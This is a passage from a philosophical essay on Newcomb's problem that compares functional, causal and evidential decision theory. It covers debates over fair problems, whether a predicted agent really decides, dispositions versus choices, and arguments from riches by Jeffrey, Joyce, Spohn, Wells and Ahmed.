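Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares claimed more narrowly that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT whenever the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome "depends only on" what it does, or would do, in the problem it faces. They offered these as reasonable conditions for calling a problem fair.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that FDT's proponents admit they can't define the class of fair problems precisely and don't explain why it is interesting. He adds that even a precise definition wouldn't settle the argument. A defender of CDT believes that two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, so counting Newcomb's problem as a success for FDT assumes that CDT calculates expected payoffs wrongly.

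In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz focuses on the phrase "depends only on". If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, CDT's defenders can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

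A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues similarly that the most useful option in a situation is the one with the best effects, and that Omega punishes exactly the people who pick it. By that definition of fairness, Newcomb's problem is unfair.

Abram Demski, who writes on UDT, answered MacAskill's complaint about vagueness with a more exact standard. A UDT agent gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value by its initial probabilities. MacAskill thought this led to absurd advice. Suppose someone initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By the initial probabilities, he said, they should still choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by those probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so the person should have hummus. The reply works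 and clarifies the standard, but the standard ranks policies, and a defender of CDT wants to know which act is best now.

Other replies defend setting aside rewards for using a particular theory. Schwarz had pointed out that if someone punished FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build one. A commenter on his post answered that no decision theory can protect its users against someone who punishes them for using it, so Schwarz's example can't count against FDT in particular.

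*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* develops this into a symmetry argument. For every being that pays a million to CDT agents, we can imagine another that pays a million to FDT agents. If we score each theory across all problems and give both beings equal weight, their payouts cancel out.

The post treats Newcomb's Revenge in the same way. An FDT agent loses there only because its simulated counterpart believes it faces the ordinary problem. If the counterpart knew about the Revenge, it would two-box, and the real agent would receive $1,001,000. The post pairs the deceptive version with "Newcomb's Apology", where the million goes to people who would one-box in the ordinary problem.

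| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Payment for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

With equal weights within each pair, the two theories score the same on the last four rows, so they score differently only on Newcomb's problem. But the equal weights are an assumption, and someone who expected to meet more enemies of FDT than enemies of CDT would have no reason to accept them.

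Newcomb's problem has a mirror image in which Omega fills the opaque box only if it predicts two-boxing. FDT and CDT agents would both take both boxes there and leave with $1,001,000, so the mirror image doesn't offset FDT's advantage in the original. An FDT agent can adapt to either rule because both reward predicted choices. If a being instead rewards theories, by paying only CDT agents, no choice an FDT agent makes will get it paid.

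A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still deny that it helps someone standing in front of the boxes. By then Omega has made its prediction, and the agent can change neither that prediction nor the theory it was using when Omega examined it.

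## Whether someone facing Newcomb's problem has a decision to make

One response to this predicament is that the agent isn't deciding anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey came to this view late in life. His 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* set out what philosophers now call EDT, and Newcomb's problem is the standard objection to it. In his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), he concluded that Newcomb's problem isn't a genuine decision problem. Fitelson (2005) notes in a review that the book's final section renounces much of what Jeffrey had said about the problem for years. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) quotes Jeffrey's comparison of the problem to Escher's picture of a staircase, where "an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started".

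Jeffrey meant this to cover all Newcomb problems, the cases where an act is evidence for a good or bad state of the world but doesn't cause that state.

### Too much evidence

Jeffrey's argument, much of which he works out in a draft chapter called *Decision*, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who faces a decision treats the probabilities of their own acts as inputs. As they make up their mind, their other beliefs may change, but only because they have become more confident about what they will do.
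2. They see an act as promoting an outcome if the outcome is more likely given the act than without it, and if both of those probabilities stay the same however likely the act becomes. For example, a gardener may think a plant has a 90% chance of surviving if she waters it and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Those figures don't move while she decides.
3. In a Newcomb problem, the person has so much evidence about how acts and states go together that the probabilities can't behave in this way.
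4. The person therefore can't see their choice as a cause of the outcome, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely.
5. If they can't see themselves as choosing freely, they don't face a decision.

The claim about evidence does most of the work. Jeffrey supports it with a formula. Let A be one-boxing and B be the opaque box being full. Let p be the agent's probability for B given A, p′ its probability for B given two-boxing, and q its probability for A given B. The rules of probability then fix the odds on one-boxing:

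P(A) / P(not A) = (q × p′) / ((1 − q) × p)

Suppose p is 90%, p′ is 10% and q is 90%. The odds are then (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so the agent must give one-boxing a probability of exactly 50%. If it keeps all three figures, it can never become more confident than that, so it can never make up its mind. This is why Jeffrey calls Newcomb problems "ill posed".

But the usual story gives only Omega's accuracy about one-boxers and two-boxers, which fixes p and p′ but not q. If the agent becomes 99% sure that it will one-box, q rises to about 99.9%. Jeffrey agrees that ordinary decision problems work this way. But by his standard, an agent who keeps p and p′ fixed while deliberating is treating one-boxing as promoting the million, which the story rules out.

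### The smoking lesion

Jeffrey's main example is the version of the smoking lesion in which a gene promotes both smoking and lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed this in the 1950s. Smoking does cause cancer, so the example is now only a thought experiment.

Jeffrey supposes that 30% of smokers deciding whether to quit have the bad version of the gene. Of those with the bad version, 90% continue smoking and 20% get cancer. Of the rest, 50% continue and 1% get cancer. For 2,000 people, that works out as follows.

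| | Continue smoking | Cancers | Quit | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad gene (600 people) | 540 | 108 | 60 | 12 |
| Good gene (1,400 people) | 700 | 7 | 700 | 7 |
| Everyone | 1,240 | 115 (9.3%) | 760 | 19 (2.5%) |

People who continue get cancer almost four times as often as people who quit, but quitting doesn't lower anyone's risk. The risk is 20% for people with the bad gene and 1% for people with the good gene, whether or not they quit.

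The figures of 9.3% and 2.5% also fail Jeffrey's test for a cause. As a smoker becomes surer about which gene they have, the figures either both move towards 20% or both move towards 1%, and the gap between them closes. Information about the gene moves them, whereas in a real decision the smoker's deliberation would. Jeffrey thinks that, on Fisher's hypothesis, the gene has already committed the smoker to a 90% or a 50% chance of continuing, and the smoker is only trying to find out how their mind "is already made up".

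Jeffrey then makes the awkward concession that this may be equally true of ordinary deliberation. Someone who asks "What do I really want to do?" is often trying to discover what sort of person they are. If so, this feature alone can't show that Newcomb problems aren't decisions. According to Jeffrey, they differ from ordinary decisions because they tie this question about oneself to a question about the rest of the world. That is strange, but it isn't obvious why it should stop someone from deciding.

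### Joyce's reply

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, answered Jeffrey in 2007. His answer rests on what he calls evidential autonomy, the thesis that a rational agent, while deliberating, may ignore any evidence it has about what it is likely to do (quoted in Liu and Price, 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*).

Suppose Maya has refilled the neighbour's car after 95 of her last 100 trips. The neighbour should use that record to guess whether she will refill it today, but Maya doesn't have to rely on it. If she decides to drive past the petrol station, that decision is new evidence that she won't refill the tank, and it is much better evidence than her record.

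Joyce explains this by treating a decision as a belief that makes itself true. If Maya becomes certain that she has decided to refill the tank, then under the right conditions she has decided to, and the decision leads to the act. Adopting a belief about what she has decided gives her the evidence for it, which would be wishful thinking on almost any other subject. Joyce doesn't think she should choose at random, though. Her confidence that she will refill the tank rises as refilling comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain.

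The same goes for an agent facing Omega. The 50% in Jeffrey's formula is only the agent's starting point. Once it decides to one-box, its decision outweighs whatever the statistics suggested about its act. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to EDT.

Autonomy applies only to the agent's evidence about its own act. If Omega is 90% accurate, an agent that becomes sure it will one-box should also become about 90% sure that the box is full. That is a reason to one-box under EDT but not under CDT, so Joyce's reply to Jeffrey doesn't resolve the original disagreement.

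Some philosophers reject the idea that people can justifiably believe whatever they like about their own decisions. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts like Joyce's rest on a flawed notion of justification, and that they also imply that people are free to choose beliefs they in fact form in response to evidence.

Joyce's reply may not need that idea. Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s worked out how to measure beliefs by the bets people accept, held that whether to do something isn't "an intellectual problem" for the person deciding. Suppose the neighbour offers Maya a bet that pays her $5 if she refills the tank. Her response won't reveal how likely she thinks she is to refill it, because the bet makes refilling $5 cheaper. Isaac Levi later summed up a similar view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Joyce opposed Levi, but Liu and Price argue that the two disagree mainly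 about whether to call an intention a belief. Levi denies that Maya has a probability for her act while she is deciding, whereas Joyce thinks she has one and can change it as she decides. On either view, nothing requires the agent to keep assigning 50% to an act while deciding whether to do it.

### What this means for the payout rule

If Jeffrey is right, someone facing Newcomb's problem has no decision to make. They are finding out whether they are the kind of person Omega rewards, just as they would in the hypothetical version, where Omega pays without offering any boxes. The payout rule therefore leaves out less than it seems to, though the two versions still differ in their payoffs.

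The program version does pass Jeffrey's test. The program causes the prediction, so a one-boxing program has the same chance of getting the million however likely the programmer is to submit it.

If Joyce is right, the hypothetical version removes a real decision. Joyce limits autonomy to acts the agent is currently deliberating about and that depend entirely on the agent's decision. A person who never sees the boxes isn't in that position. When they ask whether they would one-box, they have to go by ordinary evidence, such as how they have behaved in similar situations, and becoming confident of the answer doesn't make it true. In the idle-choice version, they do have to decide which button to press.

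### Slezak's circular tree

Slezak agrees with Jeffrey that Newcomb's problem isn't a real decision problem, but thinks the fault lies in its logic. In *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), he calls this the "no box" view, which holds that the problem is ill-formed and so it is a mistake to look for a right choice. He lists Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest among those who share this view. Levi complained that the problem is underspecified, but Slezak thinks it is perfectly clear and paradoxical.

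Slezak draws a game tree with the usual four payoffs, in which the agent moves first and the predictor, a demon, moves second without seeing the agent's move. To choose well, the agent looks ahead to the demon's move. But that move is a prediction of the agent's own first move, so working it out takes the agent back to the node where it started. The tree therefore contains a copy of itself, and Slezak describes the demon as a mirror in which the agent is playing against itself.

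Slezak then reduces the problem to two sentences:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. Slezak compares this to the Liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false.

The contradiction is real, but the first of these sentences isn't part of Newcomb's problem. Someone who always did the opposite of the prediction would take both boxes when the demon predicted one-boxing, and get $1,001,000. When the demon predicted two-boxing, they would take one box and get nothing, which no theory recommends. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the demon predicted, and a one-boxer takes one, so the demon can predict either of them correctly. A better comparison might be "This sentence is true", which is consistent whether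 we call it true or false.

The circle in the tree doesn't rule out a decision either, since players in ordinary games often have to think about what the other player expects them to do. A two-boxer can also avoid the circle, because taking both boxes is better whichever move the demon makes.

Slezak also argues against philosophers who say that an earlier brain state causes both the prediction and the choice. According to Slezak, the only relevant brain state is the one that constitutes the decision, which comes too late for the demon to use. But Slezak's demon is right 95% of the time, which requires only an earlier state that usually leads to the decision.

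Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. Slezak suggests an experiment in which a computer uses this signal to put the million in the box, or leave it empty, before the person consciously chooses. If that worked, Newcomb's problem would have an ordinary causal structure. But it might not be quite the same problem, because if the activity is already the beginning of the decision, then the decision causes the payment and CDT recommends one-boxing.

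### Kment on facts that settle the act

Jeffrey worried about how agents see themselves. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, stays neutral about whether an agent in this position is free and asks how it should choose. The answer depends on the unaffected facts, those the decision has no causal influence on, such as the past and the laws of nature.

Kment starts from a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In it, a person is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. They can raise their arm or keep it down, and what they win depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe already guaranteed that they would keep it down.

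| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in each column, and the person can't affect what happened yesterday, so the usual forms of CDT recommend raising it. But given determinism, the cells with $10 never come up, so anyone who raises their arm loses $1 and anyone who keeps it down wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think the person should keep their arm down.

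According to Kment, a person assessing an act should assume that the facts it doesn't affect are compatible with it. To assess raising the arm, they should consider only pasts that lead to raising it, and the bet loses $1 in all of them. This amounts to following EDT if the unaffected facts settle what the person does, and CDT if they don't. A person who isn't sure should take a weighted average of the two.

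In Kment's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is 99% confident that the prediction is correct, so EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. Suppose that the weight on EDT is simply the agent's probability d that the unaffected facts settle its act, and that it trusts the prediction equally either way. One-boxing is then better if

d × $979,000 is greater than (1 − d) × $1,000,

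which means d must be above about 0.1%. So even a slight suspicion of determinism is enough to favour one box. The price is that Kment has to give up the usual dominance principle, which is the two-boxer's main argument. Kment offers independent reasons for restricting it, but a committed two-boxer may prefer to keep the principle and accept the odd verdict about the arm.

Determinism alone also doesn't distinguish Omega from a gene. If the past settles everything, it settles whether a person smokes as surely as it settles whether they one-box. To separate the two cases, we have to look at how the past leads to the act.

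### Four ways of paying

A simple test is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the agent's deliberation had come out differently. Here are four set-ups that can leave people with a million or a thousand dollars:

- **Coin.** Omega tosses a coin and pays the person $1,000,000 for heads or $1,000 for tails. There are no boxes.
- **Gene.** Omega fills the opaque box for people who carry a certain gene, which also makes them likely to one-box. The person then chooses, as in the smoking lesion.
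- **Device.** Omega decides whether to fill the box by its own whim. It hides a device in the box that acts on the person's brain, so that they one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. They feel as though they are deciding normally.
- **Prediction.** Omega works out how the person will reason about the boxes and fills the opaque box accordingly.

| | Would the act have been different? | Would the visible $1,000? | Would the million? |
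|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | There is no act | No | No |
| Gene | Yes | Yes | No |
| Device | No | No | No |
| Prediction | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

With the coin, the person has nothing to decide, and it would be odd to ask how much money they ought to get.

If Omega fills the opaque box according to whether someone carries a gene, that person decides only whether to take the extra $1,000. A carrier who reasons their way to two-boxing leaves with $1,001,000, so the case for taking both boxes is strong. If Omega instead used a payout rule that gave all carriers $1,000,000 and everyone else $1,000, nobody would have even that decision to make.

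The device is harder to classify because it works through the person's thoughts. They consider the boxes, find one option more convincing and act on it. But if the person had been more cautious, or greedier, or someone else entirely, Omega would have adjusted the device to produce the same result. The content of their thoughts makes no difference to what happens, so if anyone decides here, it is Omega. This distinguishes the case from ordinary life, where the laws of physics also work through people's thoughts but no one adjusts them to secure a particular choice.

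Kment's account still ranks the two acts in this case. The act doesn't affect the contents of the box and the device, but these facts determine the act, so on this account the agent should follow EDT and prefer one-boxing. That makes sense as a ranking of what the person should hope to find themselves doing, though they cannot act on it.

If we imagine the person reaching a different conclusion while the prediction stays fixed, as CDT does, only the visible thousand is at stake. If we imagine the prediction changing too, as FDT does, the million is also at stake. The outcome depends on the person's reasoning in both cases, so they have a decision to make. But imagining a different conclusion doesn't settle whether the million is part of what they are deciding.

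### A predictable chess program

Determinism seems to threaten this test. If the past determines what the person concludes, they could not have concluded anything else, and it may seem pointless to ask what would have happened if they had.

A chess program is just as predictable. If it uses no randomness and moves its knight to f3 in a certain position, it will make the same move when we set up that position again. It still calculates the move, by comparing the available moves and picking the one it rates highest. If an enemy pawn had been guarding f3, it might well have picked another. None of this requires that the same program could have made a different move in the same position.

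Suppose someone wants the program to move its knight to f3 and keeps altering it until it does. They could have started with any chess program and got the same move. The device works the same way. The original and altered programs are both deterministic, but only the original's move depends on how it evaluates the position.

So the test is compatible with determinism if we read it as a question about what the outcome depends on. There is still a puzzle about what to change when we imagine a different conclusion. In a deterministic world, if a person had chosen differently, either a law of nature would have failed or the world would have begun differently. Schwarz explains that many philosophers expect trouble for CDT if it has to accept either of these. He discusses Gallow's 2023 attempt to avoid both and isn't convinced by it.

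A person who can't avoid being predicted can still act on reasons. A critic might nonetheless hold that accurate prediction rules out choice. Suppose someone can predict which side of the bed a man will get out of every morning for a month, even though he would win $100,000 by fooling them. He seems not to be in full control of what he does, but he lacks only the ability to be unpredictable. A one-boxer doesn't need that ability, since she is happy for Omega to predict her correctly.

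### Is a disposition any easier to change than a gene?

Omega decides whether to fill the box by examining what a person was like yesterday. By the time the person sees the boxes, they can no more change yesterday's disposition than a smoker can change their genes. That disposition leads to both the million and the choice, just as the gene in Fisher's story leads to both cancer and smoking. So if it makes sense to leave the thousand behind, it should also make sense for a smoker who believes Fisher to quit.

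The reply is that a disposition to one-box and a smoker's gene come about differently. The person is disposed to one-box because of how they weigh a million dollars against a thousand, and they do this same weighing when they deliberate. A smoker's views about smoking played no part in giving them the gene.

The difference would show if the visible box held $2,000,000. Almost everyone would take both boxes, and an Omega that predicts reasoning would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. But people with the gene would still have it, so an Omega that went by genes would keep filling the box for them and would now usually be wrong.

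Some decision theories treat the cases differently for this reason. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents a forerunner of FDT that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but agrees with CDT in Solomon's Problem, a relative of the smoking lesion. The agent in this theory regards itself as a computation that can be correlated with other processes, including a prediction of its reasoning but not a gene.

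A passage quoted in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a similar point about envy. If Omega rewards genes, a person might envy someone else's genes. But when Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one, Rachel envies Irene only for her choice.

A defender of CDT can accept that reasons shaped the disposition and still deny that someone who first hears of the problem today can affect that disposition. Whether this person's case is like the smoker's depends on whether today's deliberation is the same reasoning that Omega examined yesterday or only a later effect of it.

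## Whether the million rewards a choice or a disposition

One-boxers often try to settle the dispute by looking at who gets rich. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, sets out the argument behind this taunt:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
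3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

Some one-boxers argue more directly that one-boxing has the higher expected return, and that a rational person picks the option that maximises it. Wells objects that this assumes the conclusion, because "expected return" in this sense is what EDT tells people to maximise. The numbered argument doesn't have this flaw, because both sides accept premise 1. Two-boxers therefore need another explanation of why one-boxers are rich.

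Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting people and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed, and said two-boxers end up poorer because they never had a million to choose. Most of them faced an empty opaque box, so they got the most they could, which was $1,000. Most one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but left $1,000 of it behind.

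A two-boxer can accept that the million works like a payout rule on types, since Omega has already paid or withheld it according to what sort of person the agent is. Only the thousand depends on what the agent now does, so the two-boxer can say that one-boxers go wrong by treating the million as something they can choose.

### Does Omega reward irrationality?

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to saying that Omega rewards people *for* irrationality. Omega fills the box if it predicts one-boxing. CDT's defenders consider one-boxing irrational, but Omega's rule doesn't depend on that judgment. Greene thinks Gibbard, Harper and Lewis probably meant only that Omega rewards an act that happens to be irrational.

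Lewis did consider a predictor whose rule refers to irrationality. He imagined Omega changing sides and leaving the million only if it predicts the choice that is irrational by EDT's standards, whichever that is. The person knows about this rule and trusts Omega's predictions. There are three possibilities:

- Suppose one-boxing is the irrational choice. Then people who one-box almost certainly find the million and people who two-box almost certainly don't, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
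- Suppose two-boxing is the irrational choice. Then the million goes to two-boxers, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- Suppose the two choices are equally good. Then neither is irrational, Omega never leaves the million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Each supposition contradicts itself, so nobody could face this problem. If an EDT follower expects only one of the acts to come with a large enough reward, EDT recommends that act. So an EDT follower can never be sure, when choosing, that the irrational choice will come with a million and the rational one won't, whereas a CDT follower facing Newcomb's problem can be almost sure of this.

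Some people suggested to Lewis that the problem was possible after all. An EDT follower might think, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there's almost certainly no million for me, so I should take both boxes." Lewis replied that someone who is still deliberating can't already be certain of doing the rational thing.

Lewis had hoped both sides could agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently deny this, and called the result a standoff.

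### A causal graph with a disposition in it

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, makes it easier to see what each side is comparing. For Newcomb's problem, we can draw one arrow from the agent's disposition to its act and another from the disposition to Omega's prediction. Arrows then run from both the act and the prediction to the money. No arrow connects the act and the prediction, but they usually match because the disposition causes both.

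The earlier model with imperfect dispositions fits this graph. Omega reads people's dispositions correctly 95% of the time, and 95% of people act in line with their dispositions. These are the average payoffs:

| | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to one-box | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Disposed to two-box | $50,000 | $51,000 |

If we change only the act, we stay in the same row, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Changing the disposition moves us to the other row. Allowing for the 5% who act out of character, people disposed to one-box average $950,050, which is $899,100 more than the $50,950 average for people disposed to two-box.

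Erasing the arrow from the act to the money turns this graph into the payout rule. People disposed to one-box still average exactly $950,050, and people disposed to two-box still average exactly $50,950, because in this model Omega misreads people as often as they act out of character. The payout rule therefore keeps the comparison that favours one-boxing but removes the $1,000 difference within each row.

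Two-boxers and one-boxers can agree on every number in the table. They disagree about whether someone facing the boxes should compare columns or rows.

### Teaching people a decision theory

Sjölander makes the comparison of rows more exact by asking which decision theory a policymaker should teach. In his graph, the agent's decision theory replaces the disposition and influences both the act and the prediction. Another node covers everything else Omega uses to predict, such as age, sex and education. The best theory is the one that would make people richest on average if everyone followed it.

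Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows theory d, the average payoff is

x × Pr(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − Pr(Omega predicts two-boxing under d)).

CDT followers all take both boxes, and EDT followers all take one if Omega is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that Omega predicts two-boxing. CDT followers gain x from the visible box and lose z × Δ from the opaque one, so CDT does better if

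Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 1/1,000. MathWorld's condition for one-boxing has the same threshold, but it is a threshold on the correlation between the act and the prediction. Δ measures how much a change of decision theory would *cause* the prediction to change, which can be much less than the correlation.

Suppose Omega predicts from age alone, because almost everyone under forty one-boxes and almost everyone older two-boxes. Its predictions are usually right, but teaching a sixty-year-old to one-box doesn't change her age, so Omega still leaves her box empty and she loses $1,000 by one-boxing. If Omega also studies eye movements and brain activity, the lessons might change what it sees. Sjölander thinks the standard story includes an effect like this, in which case teaching EDT can make people much richer.

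Under Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, people should maximise their own payoff under an intervention, rather than the average across the population. He proves that it is the best theory to teach if people's beliefs are accurate and their theory affects their payoff only through their acts. In Newcomb's problem, the theory can also affect the payoff through Omega's prediction, so the proof doesn't apply. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing and does worse than EDT whenever Δ is above the threshold.

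A two-boxer can still accept this whole analysis. The policymaker acts before Omega makes its prediction, like someone choosing a program in advance. Teaching a theory that recommends one-boxing can be a good policy even if a student who later sees the boxes would gain $1,000 by ignoring the lesson.

### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

Wolfgang Spohn wants to show that CDT recommends one-boxing even to someone already facing the boxes. He was a committed two-boxer from 1976, but came to find the complaint that irrationality is being rewarded "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that the usual causal graphs leave out the agent's decision.

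An ordinary decision graph contains the act, the prediction and the money. Spohn adds a node for the decision situation, meaning the whole state of mind that leads to the act, including the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. He calls the result a reflexive decision graph. CDT's recommendation then depends on which node the arrow to the prediction starts from.

In 1982, Ellery Eells traced the correlation between act and prediction to an unknown factor that influences both the prediction and the decision situation. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from their act. The act therefore gives them no further evidence about what is in the box, and even evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing.

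In Spohn's graph, the decision situation influences the prediction. Deciding to one-box therefore causes Omega to fill the opaque box and the agent to take only that box. A CDT follower who counts both effects should decide to one-box. The decision comes before the prediction, so nothing influences the past.

Spohn makes the same distinction with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, giving up smoking doesn't prevent cancer. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person wouldn't want to smoke, and so wouldn't smoke.

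Spohn's approach applies more easily to Kavka's toxin puzzle. The billionaire asks for an intention by midnight, so the decision can come before the brain scan and cause both the payment and the drinking. Spohn holds that someone who has really decided to drink also refuses to reconsider the next day. In his view, they should make that decision, collect the money and then drink the toxin. Kavka would doubt that anyone can sincerely make that decision.

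In Newcomb's problem, the person usually hears about the boxes only after Omega has made its prediction. Spohn admits this may be the weak part of his account. He answers that a rational person was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if they have never thought about it.

People can have beliefs they have never considered, but the comparison creates a problem for Spohn. If the commitment already existed yesterday, today's deliberation only uncovers it, which is close to Jeffrey's view that the person has no decision to make. If today's deliberation could still go either way, it comes too late to cause the prediction, and CDT recommends two-boxing again. Schwarz interprets Spohn as advising people to commit to one-boxing in advance, even if they don't expect to meet Omega.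 That may be good advice, but Schwarz doesn't count carrying out such a commitment as making a decision.

### Chappell and AdamBell

In the comments on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell and a forum member, AdamBell, disagreed about what earns the million. AdamBell argued that a decision is irrational if it comes from an irrational way of making decisions. People trust dominance reasoning because it is supposed to give better results whatever the circumstances. But people who rely on it in Newcomb's problem get worse results, so AdamBell concluded that it can't be a rational procedure. Chappell replied that the worse results might only mean that Omega punishes people disposed to reason rationally.

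Chappell holds that one-boxers get the million because they are disposed to take one box. On this view, the best outcome would be to have that disposition and then, by some fluke, take both boxes. This outcome is the $951,000 cell in the table above.

AdamBell answered that a perfect Omega predicts what people choose and would foresee the fluke. Someone disposed to one-box who nevertheless takes both boxes would find the opaque box empty. The disposition therefore matters only if it affects the choice, and Omega could use any other information that helps it predict correctly.

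Part of this disagreement is about how Omega predicts. A fluke pays only if its cause affects the act but not the prediction. That can happen if Omega looks only at dispositions, but if it also foresees flukes, the graph needs another arrow from the cause of the fluke to the prediction.

A good test case is the involuntary one-boxer, who means to press the button for both boxes but has a muscle spasm and presses the button for one. An involuntary two-boxer makes the opposite slip. Here is what each gets from an Omega that foresees button presses and from one that goes by what people mean to do.

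| | Omega foresees the press | Omega goes by what they mean to do |
|---|---|---|
| Means to press "one" and does | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Means to press "both" and does | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Means to press "both", presses "one" | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Means to press "one", presses "both" | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If Omega predicts button presses, the involuntary one-boxer gets the million despite being disposed to two-box. That supports AdamBell's claim that the disposition is irrelevant. But it doesn't show that the million rewards a *choice*, because Omega paid for a predicted button press that the involuntary one-boxer didn't choose to make.

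The case also doesn't show that anyone can get the million by pressing "one" at the last moment. A two-boxer can say that the involuntary one-boxer is lucky to be prone to spasms that Omega can foresee. On this view, if the spasm hadn't happened, the million would still have been there, along with another $1,000. The case separates the act from the disposition, but it doesn't settle whether changing the act would change the prediction.

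AdamBell eventually granted that one-boxing might not be the rational choice even though it is rational to be disposed to one-box, but cared more about finding a decision theory that wins. AdamBell also asked whether the debate was just about which of these questions decision theory should study. Chappell thought there was more to it, because two-boxers already accept that one-boxing is the better disposition, and nobody would disagree with one-boxers if they claimed only that.

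### Envying someone's choice

Yudkowsky thinks two-boxers can't separate the disposition from the choice so easily. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he defends the principle that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice. If all they envy is a choice, they should make it themselves.

His example is Joyce's dialogue between Irene, who refuses the thousand, and Rachel, who takes it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits she does, since being the sort of person who refuses would have made her rich. But she denies that this makes refusing rational. She envies the options Irene had, and thinks Irene should have taken the thousand as well.

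Yudkowsky replies that Irene didn't need a special gene or a particular way of thinking to get the million, so Rachel envies only Irene's choice. Chappell says that Rachel wishes she had a one-boxer's disposition, not that she had made Irene's choice, because Omega would then fill the box and she could surprise everyone by taking both.

Rachel envies Irene's full box. If she had that box and still took both, she would get $1,001,000. If she took only the opaque box, as Irene did, but hers was still empty, she would get nothing. She has reason to envy Irene's choice only if making it would also have changed the prediction, which two-boxers deny.

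The principle therefore can't refute CDT by itself. But it puts some pressure on Rachel's explanation, because the "type" she envies is just being someone who would choose as Irene does. Rachel can't complain that Omega rewarded a feature unrelated to how people choose, as she could if it had rewarded eye colour.

### Do one-boxers and two-boxers have equal opportunities?

Wells uses eye colour to argue that the two cases are alike. In his example, Bluecomb, an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who appears to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000 each month. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Both know their own eye colour, so even under EDT they should take both boxes. Blue is rich because of his eyes, and would get another $1,000 each month if he took both boxes.

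Suppose Omega predicts from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells says this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as Blue's eyes explain Blue's wealth, because people with the property often get the opportunity to win a million and people without it rarely do. He therefore rejects premise 2 of the argument from riches.

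A one-boxer can point out that the neural property, unlike eye colour, may be part of how someone reasons about the boxes. If so, Wells's explanation would still be true, but it would no longer compete with one based on people's reasoning.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the two-boxers' reply the "opportunity defence" and challenges it with a different kind of case. Jones can press a button marked M, which does nothing, or a button marked O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain watches for a pattern that always occurs a few seconds before anyone decides to press M. If the pattern occurs, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. The pattern never occurs, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

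This is a Newcomb problem, with M in place of one-boxing. By the time Jones chooses, Black has either reprogrammed the machine or left it alone, and pressing O pays $1,000 more in both cases. Ahmed argues that Jones nonetheless had an opportunity to get the million:

1. Jones had an opportunity to press M, since nobody was stopping him.
2. Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, since Black would always have intervened.
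3. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

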